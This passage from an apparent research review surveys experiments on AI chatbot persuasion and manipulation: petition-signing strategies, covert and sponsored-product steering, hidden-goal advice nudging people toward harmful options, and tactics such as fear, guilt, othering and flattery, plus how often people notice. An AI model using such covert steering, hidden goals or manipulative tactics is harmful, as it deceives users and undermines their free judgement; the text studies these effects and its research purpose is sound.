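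People's ratings of the chatbots also suggest that they persuade more through facts than through emotion. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues restricted the AI's length and speed, participants rated it about 12 points lower on a 0-to-100 scale for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points. If the AI's advantage had come from warmth, the ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood should have fallen most.

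The researchers also compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness, and after adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear advantage for AI over people. The groups differed in many other ways, so this can't prove that the claims themselves changed minds. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which makes it less likely that long messages persuaded people by tiring them.

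In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, so its advantage didn't come from sounding more certain.

One small study suggests that personal stories play a role. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either debate a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a fixed statement. Participants' opinions barely changed. Shifts were most likely in exchanges where the participant had told a personal story, and the chatbot's position also tended to shift after such stories. People who are already reconsidering may be more inclined to talk about their lives, so the stories may be a sign of change rather than its cause.

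### What gets people to sign a petition

Campaigns also need people to act, and facts seem to matter less for that. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both, giving 17,950 responses. Each participant chatted by text with a leading model for about seven minutes. The researchers had told the model to get the person to sign a particular petition without revealing that aim. The petitions were real and covered subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition, the treatment of pigs and the voting system. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

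Participants counted as having signed the petition only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind it and pressed the button. In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversation raised the share who did all this by 12.8 percentage points. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the conversation raised the share by 19.7 points in the second experiment, in March 2026, from about 21% to about 40%.

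Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, people gave the organisation 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They also clicked a button to raise money for it slightly more often, but that difference was no longer clear when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants. The table shows how many more people per hundred signed under each strategy than in the control group.

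| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Gain in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | pick freely from the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Planning | get the person to settle when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Escalating commitment | lead from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | stir empathy and outrage with vivid images and accounts of injustice | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
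| Anticipated regret | have the person imagine how it would feel to have done nothing | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | describe the person as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about impact | show what one person's action achieves | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | give evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

The ranges for the middle four strategies follow from the published ranking. Since the average across all eight was 19.7 points, those four must have averaged about 19. Emotional activation therefore beat facts about the issue by at most 4.4 points. With groups of this size, chance could produce a difference of about 4 points between two strategies, so the experiment is weak evidence that emotion gets more signatures than facts. The combined strategy's lead over facts was too large to attribute to chance.

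People who received emotional activation appeals reported feeling moved, but were not much more likely to sign than people who received another kind of appeal. Participants rated how strongly they had experienced each effect the strategies aimed at, and each strategy generally produced its intended effect more than any other.

All eight strategies may have worked mainly because people spent several minutes on the petition and heard a request to sign it. Every model had instructions to get a signature, so everyone outside the control group probably heard at least one request, while the control group spent that time on another subject. A plain description of the petition followed by a polite request might have achieved much of the same gain, but the experiments did not test this.

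### Persuading opponents and mobilising sympathisers

Giving facts about the issue was the least effective strategy for getting signatures but ranked at or near the top for changing opinions. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but the two approaches gained almost equal numbers of signatures. In the second, the strategies' effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were too small to distinguish from zero.

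In both experiments, a condition's effect on support was almost unrelated to its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. How much people said they had learned was closely related to changes in support, with correlations of about 0.86, but not to signing.

These figures don't rule out a relationship. The second correlation comes from only eight strategies, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed so little in the signatures they gained that chance would blur any pattern. The results for the instruction to give facts are more telling, because it had a clear advantage in changing opinions in both experiments but none in gaining signatures in either.

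The most likely explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. This was not simply because supporters were already at the top of the opinion scale.

Suppose two people talk to a chatbot about a petition to protect trees. The first thinks planning rules are already too strict. Evidence about disappearing woodland might move him from opposition to doubt, but he still won't sign. The second has always cared about trees but has never done anything about it. More evidence won't change her opinion, because she already agrees, but she may sign if someone asks her to do it now and shows her how.

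Political scientists distinguish persuasion, in the narrower sense of changing people's views, from mobilisation, which means getting people to act on views they already hold. A campaign needs both, but they require different conversations with different voters. The complaint that chatbots bypass people's reasoning applies less to mobilisation. A chatbot that helps a woman act on a view she has held for years has not obviously damaged her judgement, although pressing her to make one small commitment after another might do so.

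It is unclear how far this carries over to elections. Signing took a minute or two, and the people who signed were already at a screen. Voters usually have to go somewhere on a particular day, long after the conversation ends. The "gloating villain" letters, whose effect did have to last until polling day, raised turnout by less than two percentage points.

The experiment with donations to Save the Children shows how hard it can be to separate facts from feeling. Although the AI had instructions to rely on facts, participants rated it above the professional fundraisers on all seven effects in the questionnaire, including emotion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that people who feel convinced may give high marks for everything. But a fact about what a pound can do for a hungry child is also an emotional appeal, so a model can appeal to emotion without instructions to do so.

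### Fear, guilt and othering in Google DeepMind's experiments

Telling a model to stir outrage about the treatment of pigs is a fairly mild test of emotional manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues ran harsher tests with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on investments and one on health supplements.

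Participants fell into three groups. The first talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics. The second talked to a model with the same kind of goal, but the researchers didn't instruct it to manipulate and told it not to invent information or deceive. The third read one-sided information cards.

With help from outside experts, the researchers chose eight tactics to look for:

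- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear
- othering, which means casting some group as alien or bad
- making people doubt their surroundings or sources
- making people doubt their own perception
- making false promises
- pressing people to conform
- inventing urgency or scarcity.

A second AI model then searched the replies for these tactics. The researchers had checked its judgement against human ratings only for conversations about public policy, so they counted tactics only in those. The model with manipulative instructions used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies. The model without them did so in 8.8%, most often using fear, othering or guilt. A campaign could therefore get some manipulation from a chatbot with a prompt that doesn't ask for it.

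The manipulative instructions more than tripled the number of manipulative replies but did not clearly change the results on public policy. Both models beat the cards at strengthening people's views, changing their minds and getting them to agree to sign a petition, and neither model did significantly better than the other. In some of the other experiments, the instructions made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held about investments and more likely to change their minds about supplements.

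The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the experiment is a fair test of the instructions but a weaker test of the tactics. A model that uses its replies to frighten people may have less room for evidence, in which case the tactics could have had some effect without making the model more persuasive overall. In addition, about 70% of the replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained none of the eight tactics.

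Akbulut and colleagues then examined which tactics appeared in the conversations where people changed. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was steering them. Othering and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in people's beliefs.

These correlations don't establish that othering persuades people and fear doesn't, because a model's choice of tactic may depend on how persuadable the user already is. Someone who rejects three arguments in a row may prompt the model to try a threat, but is unlikely to change their mind whatever it says next. In the same way, patients on the strongest drugs may die more often because doctors give those drugs to the sickest people. Othering could look more persuasive than it is if users who already dislike some group invite the model to join in and are easy to push further.

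Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers examined up to eight tactics and four outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and they present the results as exploratory. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. To measure the effect of fear, they would need to randomly assign which conversations included it, as Brader did with music in campaign ads.

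The experiments also give some support to the distinction between opinions and actions. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to commit to an action or commit money, but their existing views strengthened less. However, the researchers adapted the topics and materials to each country, which may explain the differences.

### Whether a flood of partly false facts is manipulation

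None of the eight tactics covers a false statistic stated calmly, so a chatbot could make 37 claims in a conversation, get a third of them wrong and still score zero for manipulation.

A conversation with 37 claims in 14 minutes averages about one claim every 23 seconds. Someone could look up any one of them, but could hardly check them all while also reading the next message. A list of claims can therefore look like rational persuasion even when the reader has little chance to check them all.

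The participants in the British experiments did not seem to do this checking in their heads either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones. People have not been rationally persuaded if their agreement doesn't depend on whether the evidence is true, even if most of it happens to be good.

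That does not necessarily mean someone has manipulated that person. The accounts of manipulation differ on this, mostly because they require different things of the persuader.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally exploits a weakness. Voters can see a chatbot's false claims without seeing that they are false, and people can check only so much, which is the kind of weakness the definition covers. A campaign that counts on voters being unable to check all the claims would meet the definition, but one that expected its chatbot to be accurate probably would not.

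Noggle's account defines manipulation in terms of faulty mental states, and believing a false statistic is one. In the 1996 version, though, the manipulator must be trying to produce the fault. A campaign manager might say she only wanted a well-informed chatbot and the errors were accidental. That defence is weaker if she knows that about 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate. She still isn't trying to create false beliefs, but she has accepted them to get a larger persuasive effect.

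Klenk's account gives the clearest grounds for objecting to a manager who chooses a chatbot's instruction only because it works. On that account, the manager would be manipulating voters even if every claim turned out to be true, as would a developer who rewards a model for every shift in opinion. This is a strange verdict on an accurate conversation, but it identifies what is wrong with choosing instructions solely by how far they shift opinion.

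A flood of claims, some of them false, therefore fails as rational persuasion on almost any view, and it becomes manipulation once the people behind it know about the errors and carry on. A flood of true claims is harder to judge, because the answer depends on why making more claims persuades people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are ordinary reasoning, but the third is a shortcut that works equally well for a weak case with many bad arguments.

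The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but the follow-up after five to ten months provides weak evidence that the AI's messages didn't merely overwhelm people. Psychologists have found that opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster. If the messages had merely overwhelmed people, the AI's effect might have faded faster than the human persuaders' did, but it did not seem to. The evidence is weak because so little of either effect remained.

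People who deploy a chatbot can at least influence how truthful it is. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. Both kinds of model shifted beliefs substantially. Participants who heard the theory promoted rated their model as more informative, and came away trusting AI more, than those who heard it debunked.

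Telling the chatbot to provide only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy theories. This is consistent with the British finding that lies are no more persuasive than truths, because a model can argue either side of housing policy with true claims but soon runs out of them when defending a false conspiracy theory. The instruction is less reliable in elections, where Lin and colleagues' chatbots made inaccurate claims despite being told to stick to facts. Corrections also reversed the effect of the conspiracy conversations, though in ordinary life someone would first have to notice that a correction was needed.

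### Voice, video and long relationships

Nearly all of this evidence comes from typed conversations with strangers. Emotion might matter more when people can hear a sympathetic voice or see a face, and facts might matter less, because speech conveys them more slowly than text.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that a spoken conversation with the model shifted people's stated party preferences 65% as much as a conversation with another person did. A week later, the effect had almost disappeared. Based on these results, OpenAI rated the voice version as a low risk for persuasion and the text version as slightly above the threshold for medium risk.

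A larger experiment suggests that what a talking chatbot argues matters more than how agreeable it is. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 British adults. Some talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). The researchers told the model which position to hold, if any, but did not tell it to persuade.

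| Model's instructions | Change compared with the control group, on the 0 to 10 scale |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| No position | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |

The largest of these shifts is equivalent to almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the effects of typed conversations. The model that produced it had no instructions to persuade, but GPT-4o was evidently already biased in that direction, since it moved people the same way when it had no position to defend.

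The model flattered or gave way to users in at least 87% of conversations in every group. These users enjoyed the conversation more and thought the model was more persuasive, but their opinions did not shift more than other people's. The model used evidence in 98% of conversations where it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% where it argued that feminism had gone too far. When arguing that feminism had gone too far, it often hedged or changed the subject, and it addressed the reasons of only a quarter of the people who disagreed with it.

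Frantzi and colleagues did not control how much the model flattered people or how much evidence it gave, so their result is only tentative further support for the view that chatbots persuade more through facts than through emotion. The effect of flattery is hard to estimate because very few conversations had none. There may also be fewer good arguments for the "too far" side. The experiment had no group who typed, so it can't show whether speech makes a chatbot more or less persuasive.

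The other recent test of speech is very small. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people spoke with a model for four turns and changed their views more than a control group did. They could also read a transcript as they talked, so this was partly a test of text.

The best clues about video come from research on political messages and human conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite recent large studies that found video only slightly more persuasive than text, and found that adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to video calls did not make them more persuasive. This is some evidence against the idea that a warm face would make a chatbot much more persuasive. But an artificial face might look and sound exactly as each viewer would like, which a person on a video call can't do.

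The largest gap in the evidence is about long relationships with chatbots. Someone who has confided in a companion app for a year may trust it as they would a friend, and friends can sway people in ways that strangers can't. The closest experiment is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), in which a chatbot quietly argued against its users' views on universal basic income and shifted those views by only 0.034 standard deviations. The researchers chose that subject because few people have strong feelings about it, and the chatbot raised it only when it could do so without arousing suspicion. It would be a very different kind of appeal if a companion told a devoted user that it was afraid of what one candidate would do to them both.

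## Whether people notice when a chatbot is steering them

The fourth premise of the argument about elections is that people do not notice the persuasion. Noticing can mean several things, and a person can do one without doing another. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which local candidates would keep her library open, and somebody has secretly instructed the chatbot to favour a candidate called Reed.

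- She may know that she is talking to a machine.
- She may sense that the chatbot is trying to persuade her of something.
- She may work out that it is promoting Reed.
- She may spot a bad argument, such as the claim that Reed must be good for libraries because so many people are voting for him.

People easily recognise that they are talking to a machine, but knowing this gives them almost no protection against persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot. Afterwards, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI, including those who had seen no label. Three in ten people in the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing one. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label did not show which side the chatbot was on.

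### The book-shopping experiment

The best evidence on whether people sense persuasion, and can say what a chatbot is promoting, comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. A program secretly selected a random fifth of the books shown to each person to be sponsored, so a reader unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

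There were five groups:

- **Search:** readers used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top.
- **Neutral chatbot:** a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuading chatbot:** the chatbot had instructions to push readers strongly towards the sponsored book and never to reveal that it was doing so.
- **Labelled chatbot:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but readers received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books.
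- **Covert chatbot:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade readers without raising suspicion.

Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the choice of model made no clear difference. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection accuracy | Accuracy among those who noticed bias |
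|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 24.4 |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8 | 10.7 | 3.6 | 37.6 |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2 | 22.3 | 17.9 | 80.1 |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 87.3 |
| Covert chatbot | 40.7 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 68.0 |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot hardly changed what people chose, but telling the chatbot to persuade them nearly tripled the share who picked a sponsored book.

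The accuracy figures need some explanation. After choosing, readers answered whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then ticked the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of ticked books that really were sponsored. Someone who ticked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. For the persuading chatbot, the average score is therefore roughly the share who noticed bias multiplied by their accuracy:

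0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

So the score is low mainly because few people reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was pushing.

Some people report bias whatever they see. Among people who used the search page, 11.7% reported bias, and the books they named were sponsored about as often as chance would predict. The persuading chatbot raised the share reporting bias by only about 11 percentage points, while it raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 39 points. The share reporting bias with the covert chatbot was not clearly different from the share with the search page, although the few readers who did report it mostly named sponsored books.

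Compared with the search page, the persuading chatbot led 39 more readers in a hundred to choose sponsored books, and the covert one led 18 more to do so. A company that wants to go unnoticed would lose about half the effect, at least with instructions like these.

How the chatbots persuaded people helps explain why so few noticed. Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to look for eleven tactics in the conversations. The persuading chatbot praised almost every sponsored book, wrote 67 more words about it than about the others, and very occasionally made something up. But the tactics most closely linked to readers' choices were describing the other books flatly or hedging them with warnings. Readers can discount praise when they hear it, but to discount a flat description they would have to know that the book deserved a better one. The covert chatbot described the other books much more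 fully, which seems to be part of the reason it persuaded fewer people.

These links between tactics and choices are correlations, because each model selected which tactic to use and when. Still, the tactic would be easy to use in politics. A chatbot could describe one candidate's record warmly and in detail, and the other's in a single accurate but dull sentence.

### What the "Sponsored" label and the debriefing changed

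With the warning and labels, the share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower, at 55.5% rather than 61.2%. That difference could be chance, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. The labelled and covert groups also took part about two weeks after the others, so the comparison assumes that the two sets of readers were alike.

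Only 39.9% of the labelled group said they had noticed bias, which is odd because they had all been warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and the promoted books carried a label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the labels without connecting them to what the chatbot was telling them. Many readers may instead have made the connection but not called it bias, since shops routinely promote some of their stock openly. If so, the question probably also failed to count some people in the other groups who had noticed the promotion. A reader could have thought the chatbot was pushing one book and still have answered no.

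After the shopping task, readers could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, because people who had given in to pressure would have been more likely to take the money. However, more than six in ten readers in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Most of them evidently didn't care much which book they got, so they would have been easy to sway.

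The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in the three groups with a persuading chatbot, by 3 points with the neutral chatbot, and hardly at all with the search page. Of the roughly 150 readers who had first kept their book with the persuading chatbot, 26 now gave it up, but most still wanted it. Susser and colleagues wrote that people who find out they have been manipulated feel played, and some of those 26 may have felt that way.

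The fall was just as large in the labelled group, who had known about the promotion from the start, so the debriefing must have given them information that the labels had not. The debriefing described an experiment on manipulation by AI, which sounds much worse than the label "Sponsored".

### When people have a reason to look

People notice steering far more when somebody gives them a reason to. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 British adults spent ten minutes with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, then chose between two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The assistant had secret instructions to favour one of the novels, which the researchers picked at random.

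Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants said that the assistant had tried to influence them, and 96% of those correctly named the book it favoured. The researchers had told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they paid a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering. Participants also had only two books to compare, which made the steering easier to spot. Salvi and colleagues' readers had no such hint or bonus and had many more books to keep track of.

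Noticing the steering did not stop it from working. About 36% of participants would have chosen the other novel if the assistant had favoured it, and the effect was still clear among those who had noticed. It was somewhat stronger among those who hadn't, though that difference could be chance. *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore* were similar in price and rating, so a person with no preference might knowingly take the assistant's suggestion and lose nothing by it. The assistant may also have pushed some people harder than others, making them more likely both to notice and to follow. The result therefore can't show that noticing is useless, but it counts against the assumption that people who notice an influence can simply correct for it.

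There is a little evidence of the same thing in politics. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites earlier work by Fisher and colleagues, in which politically biased models moved people's opinions towards the model's side, even when that side was not their own. People who recognised the bias shifted nearly as much as those who did not.

Very few people report manipulation during the conversation itself. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at set points. They could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the messages that contained a tactic. They most often flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings or memories, but only 14% of the time. They flagged flattery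 4% of the time. With both tactics, they followed the chatbot's recommendation more than 70% of the time.

Flagging a message takes effort, so somebody planning a trip may well notice the flattery and carry on without flagging it. The study also didn't test a version of the chatbot without the tactics, so nobody knows how many people would have followed the same recommendations anyway. The more useful result is that people who were better at telling true news from false flagged more messages but followed the chatbot's recommendations about as often as everyone else.

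### Hidden aims in advice about money and personal troubles

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advice that would have done people more harm than a recommendation for a sponsored novel. The 233 participants faced either three decisions about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or three personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget and one that needed a costly subscription. For the personal problems, they were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

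Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. Some talked to a version instructed to help them. Others talked to a version with a hidden scoring system, which awarded 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

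In decisions about money, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative version of the chatbot. The paper gives two figures for the helpful version, 28% and 36%. In decisions about personal troubles, the rate was about 42% with the manipulative versions and 13% with the helpful one. The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched, so a hidden goal was enough to raise the rate.

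The researchers never asked participants whether they suspected anything, but some mentioned suspicions in their written comments. The table shows the percentage who did.

| Version | Decisions about money | Personal troubles |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0 | 2.5 |
| Hidden goal | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 28.9 | 9.7 |

When the decision was about money, suspicion was clearly more common with the manipulative versions. When it was about a personal problem, the differences could be due to chance. The list of tactics may have made people more suspicious without making the chatbot more effective, but this is far from certain because each group had only about forty people.

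Sabour and colleagues conclude that most participants were unaware of the manipulation, partly because between 76% and 87% of them called the manipulative versions helpful. This is weak evidence, because people often find a salesman helpful while knowing that he is selling. The written comments show only the minimum number of participants who were suspicious, since someone can have a suspicion and not mention it. Participants also had little reason to be careful, because they were deciding on behalf of an imaginary person with a ready-made problem.

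Heavy-handed manipulation can be obvious. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people while developing a tool that flags manipulative messages. The interviewees often recognised the first version of the researchers' manipulative chatbot without the tool's help, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. One participant said it felt as if the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". This person sensed the intent to persuade but could not identify the method, which makes it hard to argue against.

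### Emotional wording and bad arguments

A person who knows what a chatbot is promoting can still fall for a bad argument. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether emotional wording makes bad arguments harder to spot. Its co-author Michael Klenk is the philosopher who defines manipulation as indifference to reasons.

Researchers took 200 short fallacious arguments from teaching materials on logic, such as the claim that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people are keeping them. Language models then wrote 800 emotional versions meant to keep the same faulty logic. For the ferret argument, a model added a sentence inviting readers to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room. Other versions replaced neutral words with loaded ones or added a personal story. Three people judged each argument, recording which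 fallacy it contained, if any, how convincing it was and which emotion they felt most strongly.

Readers called 91% of the original arguments fallacious and 86% of the emotional ones. They were also worse at naming the type of fallacy in the emotional versions. Their F1 score fell from 0.56 to about 0.48, a 14.5% drop. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many fallacies of each type people found with how often they were right when they named that type. Yet the emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. Most ratings for both kinds of argument were the lowest possible, so readers who missed the flaw in an argument evidently didn't always believe it.

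The emotion that readers reported made more difference. The table compares each emotion with feeling nothing in particular.

| Emotion the reader felt | How convincing the argument was | F1 score for naming the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | more convincing | 0.53 |
| Anger | less convincing | 0.50 |
| Surprise | no clear difference | 0.46 |
| Disgust | less convincing | 0.46 |
| None | (comparison) | 0.44 |
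| Sadness | more convincing | 0.34 |
| Fear | more convincing | 0.28 |

Readers who felt fear or sadness were more likely to find an argument convincing and to miss its fallacy. Readers who enjoyed an argument were also more likely to find it convincing, but they were at least as good at naming the fallacy as readers who felt nothing. Readers who felt anger or disgust were less likely to be convinced, possibly because people get angry at arguments they already reject.

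The result for fear is hard to reconcile with the theory of affective intelligence, in which anxiety makes people stop and think. But the researchers did not control what readers felt. The intended emotion of the models' text usually differed from the one people saw in it, so the table relies on readers' own reports. Seeing the flaw in an alarming argument can remove the reason to be afraid, so fear could be a result of missing the fallacy rather than its cause.

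The overall fall in detection is better evidence, because the researchers compared versions of the same arguments. But in an early check, the models had preserved the faulty logic only 89% of the time. The researchers then chose the models and methods that did this best, but some apparent mistakes may have been correct answers about arguments whose logic had changed. The experiment also included no sound arguments, a limitation Chen, Greschner and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether emotional wording makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad or just less inclined to find fault.

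### Overconfidence about one's own resistance

People tend to believe that persuasion works on others more than on themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983, and researchers have since found it with advertising, news and political messages. In *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (2004), Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton compared how much people thought they and others had been persuaded with how much attitudes had actually changed. People judged the effect on others fairly well but underestimated the effect on themselves.

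The classic experiments on what can be done about this are in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), by Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues. The researchers taught students to distinguish adverts that quoted a genuine expert from adverts that used a fake one, such as an actor dressed as a stockbroker. In the last of three studies, some students first rated an advert with a fake expert. The researchers then told them that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. These students resisted dishonest adverts the most. It seems people readily accept that a trick works, but don't think they need to guard against it until they have fallen for it themselves.

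A direct test with chatbots would have people predict how far a conversation will sway them and others, and then compare both predictions with what happens. The experiments with hidden persuasion give only indirect evidence. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot and less likely to say they had been aware of manipulation. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured trust after the conversation, and people who had noticed nothing had no reason to lose trust. Sabour and colleagues found that people with low self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option when the decision was about money. Self-esteem is different from feeling immune to persuasion, but the result suggests that confident people may not always be the easiest to steer.

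### How far these results apply to voters

Most voters already prefer one party, so they would notice at once if a chatbot praised the other. Readers like those in the book experiment rarely object so strongly to a novel. Covert steering of voters should therefore be easiest in primaries and local ballot measures, where campaigns are already most persuasive.

The sponsored books were also picked at random from whatever the reader had asked to see. A real advertiser would pay to promote a thriller to people who like thrillers, which should make the promotion more effective and less noticeable. A campaign could similarly have a chatbot talk only about those of its candidate's policies that the voter already likes.

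The low stakes are less of a difference than they seem, since a voter also has little to gain or lose from her own ballot. Whether people have cause for suspicion probably matters more. Salvi and colleagues' readers had agreed to take part in studies that might deceive them, but nothing about the shopping assistant suggested that it was favouring any option. Someone who opens a chatbot on a candidate's website knows whose it is, but someone who puts the same question to the general assistant she uses for recipes and tax forms has as little reason to suspect it as those readers had. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for assistants that people take to be neutral, although the book experiment also found that persuasion was about half as strong under covert instructions.

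In the eight-week field experiment, participants assigned to persuasion also rated the chatbot as more biased. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* concludes that changing a chatbot's instructions may not be enough to make persuasion both effective and undetected. It adds that outside observers could detect covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot says. A voter who sees only one conversation can't tell whether a candidate sounds dull because of the chatbot's description or because the candidate is dull. A newspaper or regulator could ask the chatbot the same hundred questions about both candidates and compare the answers.

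## What warnings, labels and training do to resistance

The fifth premise of the argument about elections is that people who know about the persuasion are still moved by it. This can happen because noticing an influence and discounting it are separate steps. A voter who realises that a chatbot favours Reed still has to want to correct for that, and to guess how much it has moved her. If the chatbot gave her five facts about Reed's record on libraries and she knows nothing about his rivals' records, she won't learn about them by distrusting the chatbot. She may also reasonably decide that the five facts are good ones, whoever chose them.

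People can also discount an influence they haven't noticed. Someone who is generally wary of chatbots may resist a sales pitch without recognising it as one. A defence can therefore help people resist an influence without making them more aware of it, or the reverse.

### Telling people that a chatbot favours the other party

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether accusations of political bias make a chatbot less persuasive. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, had three turns to talk them out of it, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible without inventing evidence.

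Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens:

- a blank one
- a notice that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts, and are helpful tools rather than final authorities
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed
- the same warning, with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

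All the statements about Altman were true. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

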